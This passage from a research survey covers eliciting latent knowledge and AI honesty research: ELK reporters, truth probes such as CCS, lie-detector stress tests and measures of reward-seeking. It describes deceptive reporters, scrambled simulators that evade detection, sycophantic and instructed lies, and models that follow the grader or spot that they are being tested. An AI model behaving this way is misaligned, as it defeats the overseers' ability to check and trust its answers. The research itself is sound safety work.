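A human simulator has to include a person's whole model of the world and a way of drawing conclusions from it, while a direct translator only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator, particularly if the builders train a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator that only reports where the diamond is needs to translate just a few concepts, but a simulator still needs the person's whole model to answer the same question.

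This advantage can disappear when the builders train a larger predictor. The person's model stays the same size, so the simulator doesn't get more complex, but the translator might. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator might have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and finally diamonds. Christiano and colleagues don't find this example particularly realistic, but they think translation may already be complex for existing networks. If Wentworth is right that networks tend to learn natural abstractions, the translation for "diamond" could stay short.

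The simplest way to translate between two models of the world may itself run through the images. Let s′ be a state of the world in the predictor's terms and s a state in human terms. The predictor expects the images O′(s′), and a person would expect the images O(s). The intended translation is a function c that turns s′ directly into s. The indirect translation generates the images and asks which human states could have produced them:

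P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The indirect translation requires nothing beyond the two models a reporter may already contain, whereas the direct one also requires c, which may be complicated. But the indirect translation describes a real diamond and a perfect picture of one identically, because they produce the same images. A reporter could make this error even if it had no other use for a model of people.

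The indirect translation may not be simpler overall. The predictor's model and c together largely determine the person's model, so a reporter that specifies c may need few extra bits for the rest. Comparing the two would take a worked example with actual models.

Collin Burns has argued that the correct way to read the truth from a model can't need a very long description. Suppose we had a list of yes-or-no questions that people can't answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A reporter that reports what the model represents as true would answer some of them differently from one that reports what people believe. If we had the right answers, we could use them to pick out the truthful reporter. Each answer adds one bit to the description, and if each one ruled out half the remaining candidates, 30 answers would be enough to choose among a billion.

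Arguments like this usually measure complexity by program length and ignore running time. By that measure, the solution to a very hard problem is hardly more complex than a statement of the problem, because a short program can search for the solution. A neural network can use this shortcut only if it can carry out the search. Otherwise, its weights must encode the finished translator, and training has to find it. Similarly, if a person had a computer that simulated every molecule in the vault, telling them that you want to know where the diamond really is wouldn't help them find it in the simulation.

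Burns's argument is more convincing if the model already has a feature for what is true, since the builders then only have to choose among existing features. It is less helpful if the translation is a long computation that no training example has required. The argument also shows only that a short description exists, and the builders can't get the description from it because they don't have the answers to the superhuman questions.

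### Counting the work a reporter does

A penalty on computing time gives the translator a different advantage. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, so the translator can reuse the result. The human simulator has to run a separate inference from the images, even to answer a single question.

But looking up a result could also be slow. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to combine a great many of them to answer almost any question, while the simulator might reach a person's conclusion quickly. Perfect reasoning about the images would sometimes be impossibly hard, for example if they showed an encrypted message, but that doesn't help the translator if the predictor can't decrypt the message either. The builders would therefore need training cases that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Christiano and colleagues can't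 rule out that such a dataset exists, and they consider this penalty more promising than the one on complexity.

Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the images last, because they depend on the state of the diamond, so builders could penalise a reporter for all the computation the predictor does before the reporter can answer. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's calculations.

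Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen that later rips, so the camera reveals the theft. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator must wait until the predictor reaches the rip. Now suppose that the thief first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. At that point the predictor can already tell that people will believe the diamond is safe. With invented numbers for the predictor's steps:

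| Situation | Steps until the diamond's fate is clear | Steps until people's belief is clear |
|---|---|---|
| The screen later rips | 40 | 70 |
| Perfect tampering, then a possible theft | 40 | 20 |

In the second situation, the penalty favours a reporter that answers "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can predict that people will think so. This reporter answers honestly when it can determine the truth first, and saves time by answering dishonestly otherwise. If a shortcut like this ever helps during training, the builders may get a reporter that uses it.

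### Checking whether a reporter helps to predict people

In the two months after the report appeared, its publisher, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered prizes for better ideas. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to propose a new approach that would work when all the known difficulties occur together, or to explain why they could not. ARC received 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them by the counterexample that defeats them.

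Some contestants proposed penalising a reporter if its internal activations are too useful for working out what people believe. To test this, the builders would train another model to predict people's behaviour from those activations, such as how people answer when they are unsure or how uncertain they say they are. A human simulator should make these predictions much easier, because it already contains a model of people.

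The counterexample is a human simulator with scrambled workings. It gives the same answers as the unscrambled simulator, but no other model can easily extract its knowledge of people. Many cryptographers think it is plausible that almost any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with its inputs. Even less thorough scrambling would defeat these proposals. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, it may still take less after scrambling. The penalty would then select a simulator that the builders find harder to recognise.

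Christiano and colleagues had considered a related penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor and produces nonsense with another, whereas a human simulator needs only the predicted images and so works with many. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is connected to the expected predictor and producing nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy when the predictor has a short description, as it might if it applied the same few physical laws to every atom.

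### Comparing answers across cases

Builders may also be able to detect a human simulator by comparing its answers. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one of them. A translator reports tampering in both, while the simulator reports it only where people would see it.

One prize-winning proposal would require a reporter's answers to change gradually as the situation changes. For example, a thief might take one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. A translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, but a human simulator switches to saying on the tenth that the diamond is safe. The builders could penalise such sudden changes if they knew which situations were close together, but they may not be able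 to work this out from the predictor's activations. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the situation it describes.

A dishonest reporter could also learn to tell a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks alone would establish the truth. They don't know whether finding it would always be easier than answering honestly, and they call their argument against this penalty "very far from watertight".

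### Keeping the labeller out of the concept

Yudkowsky suggests restricting the concept. A learner might build a causal model with separate nodes for the strawberry, the labeller and the button. The builders would tell it to find a simple relation between the strawberry and the recorded label that doesn't go through the labeller or anything else that pushes the button. They would need a learning method whose internal model they can read well enough to say which parts are too complicated or too far downstream.

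He answers his own suggestion by arguing that a model of the labeller could reappear inside a description of the strawberry. In the training set of 10,000 objects, the labeller rejected the replicas with a visible seam and accepted the other replicas. The concept "looks like a strawberry and has no seam wider than 0.3 mm" could match all her labels while referring only to the object. But the 0.3 mm threshold (an invented figure) reflects the limits of her eyesight. A more capable learner could add many such conditions until the description of the fruit contained a detailed model of what fools her.

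Yudkowsky suggests several other restrictions. The learning method might detect when a description of the object starts to include things that belong in the labeller's node, or it might strongly favour keeping all inference about her in that node. The builders could cap the complexity of "strawberry" once the system has learned it well enough, and they could use a causal model too coarse to hide details about the labeller in. A cap would exclude an elaborate theory of her psychology, but it might well allow the rule about seams, which adds only one number.

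He proposes testing these ideas in a simple artificial world. The simulated labeller would make systematic mistakes, and the system would have a way to press the button itself. During the test, the designers would add new patterns in her mistakes or new ways of reaching the button, to imitate a system growing more capable. He thinks this may be solvable as an ordinary machine learning problem, but gives no experimental results.

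Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal in the ARC contest also relies on cause and effect. The builders find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone. They then rerun the later parts of the prediction and ask people whether the reporter's other answers make sense. If the reporter's answers follow the real causes, the consequences should be plausible. But a human simulator could check one small spot in the predictor's state for interference and, when that spot changes, describe an imaginary world without the diamond. Changing that spot is a smaller edit than changing what the predictor represents about the diamond, so the search would choose it.

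The 2021 report also discusses a strawberry that a system assembles from scratch. It may be unclear whether a given arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues suggest asking how the object came to look like one. If somebody picked it from a plant, they would then ask where the plant came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. A concept based on this history would accept the strawberry from the windowsill pot and reject every replica, however small its seam. But this concept only helps if the reporter answers the questions about history truthfully, so the builders still need a direct translator.

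### From penalties to explanations

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result for correct labels does not rule out penalties like these. In 2021, Paul Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC has since moved from comparing reporters to finding out how a network produces its behaviour. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that the original problem made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

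The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now organises much of its work around the matching sampling principle. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on many inputs and counting. ARC looks for ways to calculate that frequency from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the principle, for any network design and required precision, some such calculation does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's summary of the programme, reports a method that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights.

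Such a calculation could help because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in ordinary tests but compute them differently. *Competing with sampling* notes that nobody would have to understand the resulting explanation. It could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm could use it to estimate how the network will behave.

Trained networks are harder to handle than random ones because the calculation has to account for the structure that training gives them. Scrambling is also a problem here, because if a network's finished weights can hide how it works, inspecting them may be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. According to the researcher's summary, this part of the plan contains many half-formed ideas, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single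 non-trivial example.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also points out that it is not obvious why an explanation of a network's good training performance would cover a hidden tendency that doesn't affect that performance, such as a plan to behave badly later. The method has to use some of its limited capacity to explain that tendency, without also explaining every other irrelevant detail. The same difficulty applies to a reporter's answers about undetectable tampering, which never affect its training score.

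Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* sets out what the plan depends on. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network to do the thing being explained. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

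Even with a full explanation, the builders would still have to decide what to reward. In his summary, the researcher treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to solve. He calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of the programme. ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, its earlier proposal for telling whether an output looks good for the right reasons, while it works on understanding why models do well in training. According to the summary, nobody has yet stated the proposal as a precise mathematical conjecture.

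## Looking for the intended concept inside a trained model

A model that can predict when people will mistake a replica for a strawberry may separately represent whether an object is a strawberry and whether people would call it one. If it does, its builders could use a probe to read whether the object is a strawberry from the model's activations, instead of relying on its answers.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Training finds a direction that separates, for example, true statements from false ones. The probe can compute little by itself, so it mostly detects what the model has already computed.

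The builders still have to find the right direction. If they train the probe on the button presses, it can become a human simulator instead of a direct translator, for the same reasons as the classifier. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find the truth without labels, or with labels only for easy cases.

### A search that uses no labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) replaces labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

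For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers give a language model the question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record its activations each time. The two texts differ in their truth and in their last word. To remove the second difference, they use a step called normalisation, which subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

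Suppose, with invented numbers, that one activation averages 7.0 over the "Yes" texts and 3.0 over the "No" texts. For the question about cats it is 8.1 and 2.3, which leaves 1.1 and −0.7 after normalisation. A probe that gives this activation a weight of 2 then produces two probabilities of being true:

p⁺ = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.2)) ≈ 0.90 for the "Yes" text

p⁻ = 1 / (1 + e^(1.4)) ≈ 0.20 for the "No" text.

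Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of the following loss over all pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term measures consistency, which requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second measures confidence, and without it a probe could score perfectly by outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
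| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives a probability of 0.85 that cats are mammals. But the last row, where the answer is that they aren't, has the same loss as the first, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, the researchers used whichever reading was more accurate, so they used a little information from the correct answers.

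"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of these sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%.

The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have confused it without making it imitate the mistakes. The result is therefore limited evidence that a probe can find the truth behind a false answer. Burns and colleagues didn't test models that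 were lying.

A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), was nearly as accurate. PCA finds the direction along which data vary most, and it reached 70.1% accuracy when the researchers applied it to the differences between the paired activations. They took this as a sign that truth is prominent inside language models. The result also suggests that the consistency rule contributed little to CCS's accuracy, and that CCS might find whatever difference is most prominent.

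### A character's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency rule can't single out truth. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. A probe with

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

has a loss of exactly zero. One such feature is "the labeller would say yes". She doesn't call an object both a strawberry and not a strawberry, so her verdicts pass this test as well as the truth does.

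The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training will find it. To test this in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell to chance (50%). PCA instead separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

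In a second test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's actual sentiment badly. A third test used texts on various topics and described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion on texts about companies, although CCS did relatively well on other topics.

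The prompts made Alice's opinion unusually prominent, and a model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. So these tests don't show how often CCS would fail on ordinary text. But the builders in the strawberry example trained their model on one woman's verdicts, which could easily make those verdicts prominent.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix this by changing the normalisation step. Subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference, which is the final word. The next most prominent difference may still not be truth. The method sorts the pairs into clusters and then normalises each cluster separately. If the clusters match Alice's two opinions, this should remove her opinion too.

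Other early results were more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models, which answer truthfully in some contexts and wrongly in others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' activations even when their outputs were wrong. Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained only in truthful contexts might be reading either the correct answer or the model's output, since the two match there, but probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer.

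### When truth is not the most prominent feature

By 2025, methods that use no labels did well on standard tests. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that their method was competitive with training on human labels on tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests are too easy because no feature in them is more prominent than truth.

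They compared prompting methods, CCS, PCA and easy-to-hard probes. The easy-to-hard probes learn from correct labels on an easy task, here judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that they will work on a harder one. The next three experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, before any training to act as an assistant.

The researchers' mathematics experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, then added a sentence in which a professor gave an answer matching one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion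 did more harm because it is more prominent to the model.

The second experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. The researchers chose examples in which the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. All except the combinations of PCA probes still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

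The third used Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but all the methods except one prompting method matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content. Naming the intended concept in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will find it.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the mathematics data. If every solution is wrong, a text is true exactly when it calls its solution false, so normalisation should remove truth along with the final word. Surprisingly, CCS and PCA did about as well with only wrong solutions as with an equal mix, or better. They did significantly worse with only correct solutions, which is a problem for builders whose objects nearly all come from the supermarket.

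A final test mixed the mathematics with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer, and used the 70-billion-parameter version of the model. A good method should give the mathematics confident scores and the opinions scores in between. The researchers measured this by

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores,

with equal weight on the two kinds of item. A value of 0.5 means that the two sets of scores could have the same distribution, and values near 1 mean that the method is much more confident about the mathematics. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some ranked correct solutions well above incorrect ones. A confident score from a probe is therefore poor evidence that there was a fact for it to find.

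Combining many probes, or training one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, sometimes helped, but not reliably. The normalisation from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* did not appreciably improve results on the problems with the professor's opinion. The study left out weak-to-strong training and methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better. Canavan and colleagues also warn that failures may go unnoticed, since builders would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

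### Transfer from plain facts to sycophantic lies

Builders often have correct labels for plain facts, and a probe trained on those might work on harder questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethics.

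They used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the medical-image experiments, to score how well each probe ranked truthful items above untruthful ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks nearly all untruthful items above truthful ones. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and a probe trained on any of the five kinds also worked well on the other four.

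But these probes failed on sycophantic lies. To collect such lies, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context. They then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert user who stated an answer, and kept the cases in which the model changed its answer to agree. They paired each case with a control in which the same user preferred a different answer and the model kept its own. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55.

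They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which made true statements go against what the user expected. A probe trained on this last set scored only about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false ones above true ones.

This failure matters for the strawberry example because, in a sycophantic lie, the true answer differs from the one labellers accept. A probe can pass every test on plain facts and still be nearly useless in such cases.

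The model did have a direction that worked on every set. A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has several directions, varying in how broadly they apply. A probe trained on one kind of truth may use a mixture of them and fail where the narrow ones don't apply.

To find the general direction, builders need examples of the lies they want to catch. For sycophancy, they can collect these without knowing the right answers by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. This works only if the answer without the opinion matches what the model represents as true.

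Training a model to act as an assistant seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on four kinds of plain truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 after assistant training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

One measure of similarity between two probes gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for the usual measure. But builders can't use it to check a probe against a new kind of lie unless they already have a probe for that kind.

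The general direction was also of little use for changing the model's answers. Pushing the 8-billion-parameter model's activations along most of the specialised directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, but pushing them along the general direction slightly reduced it. A probe can therefore rely on a direction that plays little part in producing the model's answers.

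### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the labelling problem in a small game. The prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1, and then a user asks the model for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so a probe can't succeed just by reading the letter the model is about to write.

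| User | Value of the flag | Answer that the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies. The label "the true value" and the label "the prescribed answer" are the same in every example, so training on either produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two labels are always opposite, so

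AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

If the probe scores 0.006 for truth, it scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who looked only at the truth score might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or no longer represented it.

Jayabahu compared probes trained on allies alone with probes trained on both allies and rivals, always using the true value as the label. The scores below show how well the probes predict the true value in new conversations with rivals, using the last layer of each model.

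| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward to play the game | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals the same answer every time | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals the same answer every time | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

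Under perfect aliasing, the training labels can't determine whether a probe follows the prescribed answer, and the last two rows show that it doesn't have to.

Good results with allies don't show that a probe will track truth with rivals. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several instructions for deceiving rivals. For one of them, a probe trained on that instruction's ally conversations scored 0.080 for truth with rivals, while a probe carried over from another instruction scored 0.986. Both probes classified every ally conversation in the test correctly.

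A probe trained only on supermarket strawberries and objects that plainly aren't strawberries has the same problem. Jayabahu's remedy also matches the earlier one for classifiers, which is to include cases where the labels differ and label them correctly. But someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have such cases.

The perfect scores in the last column may overstate how well the remedy works. Those probes were trained on about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the flag's value, so they may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to compare two quantities to work out the value. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was then at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated the value. This suggests the probe was reading something the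 model had worked out. But none of the models reliably deceived rivals in the harder version.

Even when a probe can detect the truth in a model's activations, that information may not affect the model's answer. When Jayabahu pushed the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction of the better probe, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

### Role-play and lie detectors

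A model playing a character gives answers that fit the character's beliefs, much as a human simulator gives answers that fit the labeller's. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether role-playing also changes what the model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play people from the past, such as Darwin, and used a truth probe to score claims that those people would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through the ether.

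The scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the claims' scores by only 0.05, although the model then identified itself as the character about 98% of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.124.

The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. The probe's truth score for false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 62% after the thorough character training and 14% after the simpler version. How firmly a model defends a claim is therefore an unreliable guide to the probe's truth score for that claim.

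The small shifts suggest that a model can talk like someone with false beliefs while its representation of the truth stays mostly unchanged. The character still had some influence, because the probe consistently gave higher scores to false claims the character would have believed than to false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be tracking something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself.

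von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for such confusions directly. They collected 8,916 responses from three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers then checked whether eight existing probes ranked the true answers above the false ones.

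In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by noticing the character's prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. Three further tests each set truth against something that often goes with it:

- Likelihood: examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer is the more likely one.
- Character's belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
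- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

These are some of the scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe trained on | Own prompt | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
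| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the existing probes look useful in the first column. But in the compliance test, seven of the eight scored below chance because they ranked answers that followed the instruction above answers that were true. The exception scored 0.956 there, but only 0.196 in the first test and 0.000 in the test of the character's belief. The training set for the probe in the second row contained only true statements, so the probe could learn to recognise the instruction without any examples of lies.

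The researchers trained their own probe on facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. They added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, included both possible answers to each question, and labelled each answer by whether it was correct. In these examples the true answer was the less likely one and broke the instruction, so a probe couldn't match the labels by detecting which answer was likely or which one followed the instruction.

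As the researchers say, the perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. The result when both answers followed the character's prompt is better evidence, because no such characters appeared in training. Other confusions probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

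On this data, a probe for truth would also get the same score as a probe for what the assistant would usually say. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the assistant's usual answer, and they kept only questions that the assistant usually answers correctly. If the assistant has learned to call a good replica a strawberry, the two probes would give different results for the replica. To tell the probes apart, the builders would need questions that the assistant usually gets wrong and to which they know the right answer.

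## Testing whether a model follows its grader or the intended task

Builders can also try to infer a model's aim from its behaviour. Suppose a grader rewards programs that pass its tests, and only working programs pass. It is then hard to tell a model that aims to write working programs from one that aims to pass the tests, because both will try to write programs that work. The two strawberry concepts were similarly hard to tell apart on supermarket fruit.

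The builders could look for a problem where following the grader conflicts with doing the intended task, such as one with a faulty test. But a capable model might detect that the problem was chosen to check its behaviour. If it then predicts that the real grader will reward honest work, it will ignore the faulty test, and the builders will see the behaviour they hoped for even though the model is still following the grader.

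### What an observer can infer from behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much one can infer about a system's choices in a new situation from a full record of its past choices and their results. They assume that the system has a causal model of the world and picks the action that is best according to that model, and that the model is correct about what each action does in the environment where the record was made.

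In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The new patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had. Two different causal models agree about everything in the record but disagree about the new patients:

| | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on record, both causal models | 60% | 40% |
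| New patients, one causal model | 80% | 20% |
| New patients, the other causal model | 40% | 80% |

An observer who can't tell which causal model the system has can't predict which treatment it will choose. In the simplest version of the theorem, the observer can rule out B for a new situation z only if

P(z and A works, when the system gives A) + P(z and B fails, when the system gives B) > 1.

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can exceed the share of past patients in situation z, so the record can rule out either treatment only if more than half of past patients were in that situation.

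The example assumes that the observer knows the system's aim. If the system aims at recovery, the record guarantees that it rates A at most 0.4 worse than B, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. If it has instead learned a stand-in that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes, the guaranteed limit rises to 0.64. If nobody knows how the stand-in relates to recovery, the record guarantees no limit. Builders who have only seen a model satisfy a good grader are in a similar position.

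Records from several environments narrow the range of possible choices. But if the system learns that something has changed without learning how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

These results cover every causal model that fits the record, however odd, so a real system may be easier to predict. They also concern an observer who only watches, but builders can change what a model believes and see whether its choices change.

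### Changing beliefs about the grader

In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a method for testing whether a model follows its grader or the intended task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) aim to detect what they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

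The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding changes to itself. A model doesn't meet the definition just by getting a high reward. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object wouldn't count, because it could learn the trick without representing the person judging it.

Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt gives unreliable results. In a test from the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. In other tests, models thought the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with the user or OpenAI. One model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to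 reward that choice, so siding with the user isn't good evidence against reward-seeking.

The researchers therefore change the belief through training. They use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. For Python programs, where a list comprehension and a for-loop are two ways of building the same list, the method works as follows:

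1. Generate about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and as many in which users prefer loops.
2. Train one copy of the model on all of these documents.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops − rate when the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.

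For example, if these rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit of using comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero.

The researchers added the opposing preference after a version with only one belief failed. In that version, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so it used comprehensions. A model that tries to help users might similarly assume that users like whatever the grader rewards. It has less reason to assume this if the documents describe users who prefer the opposite.

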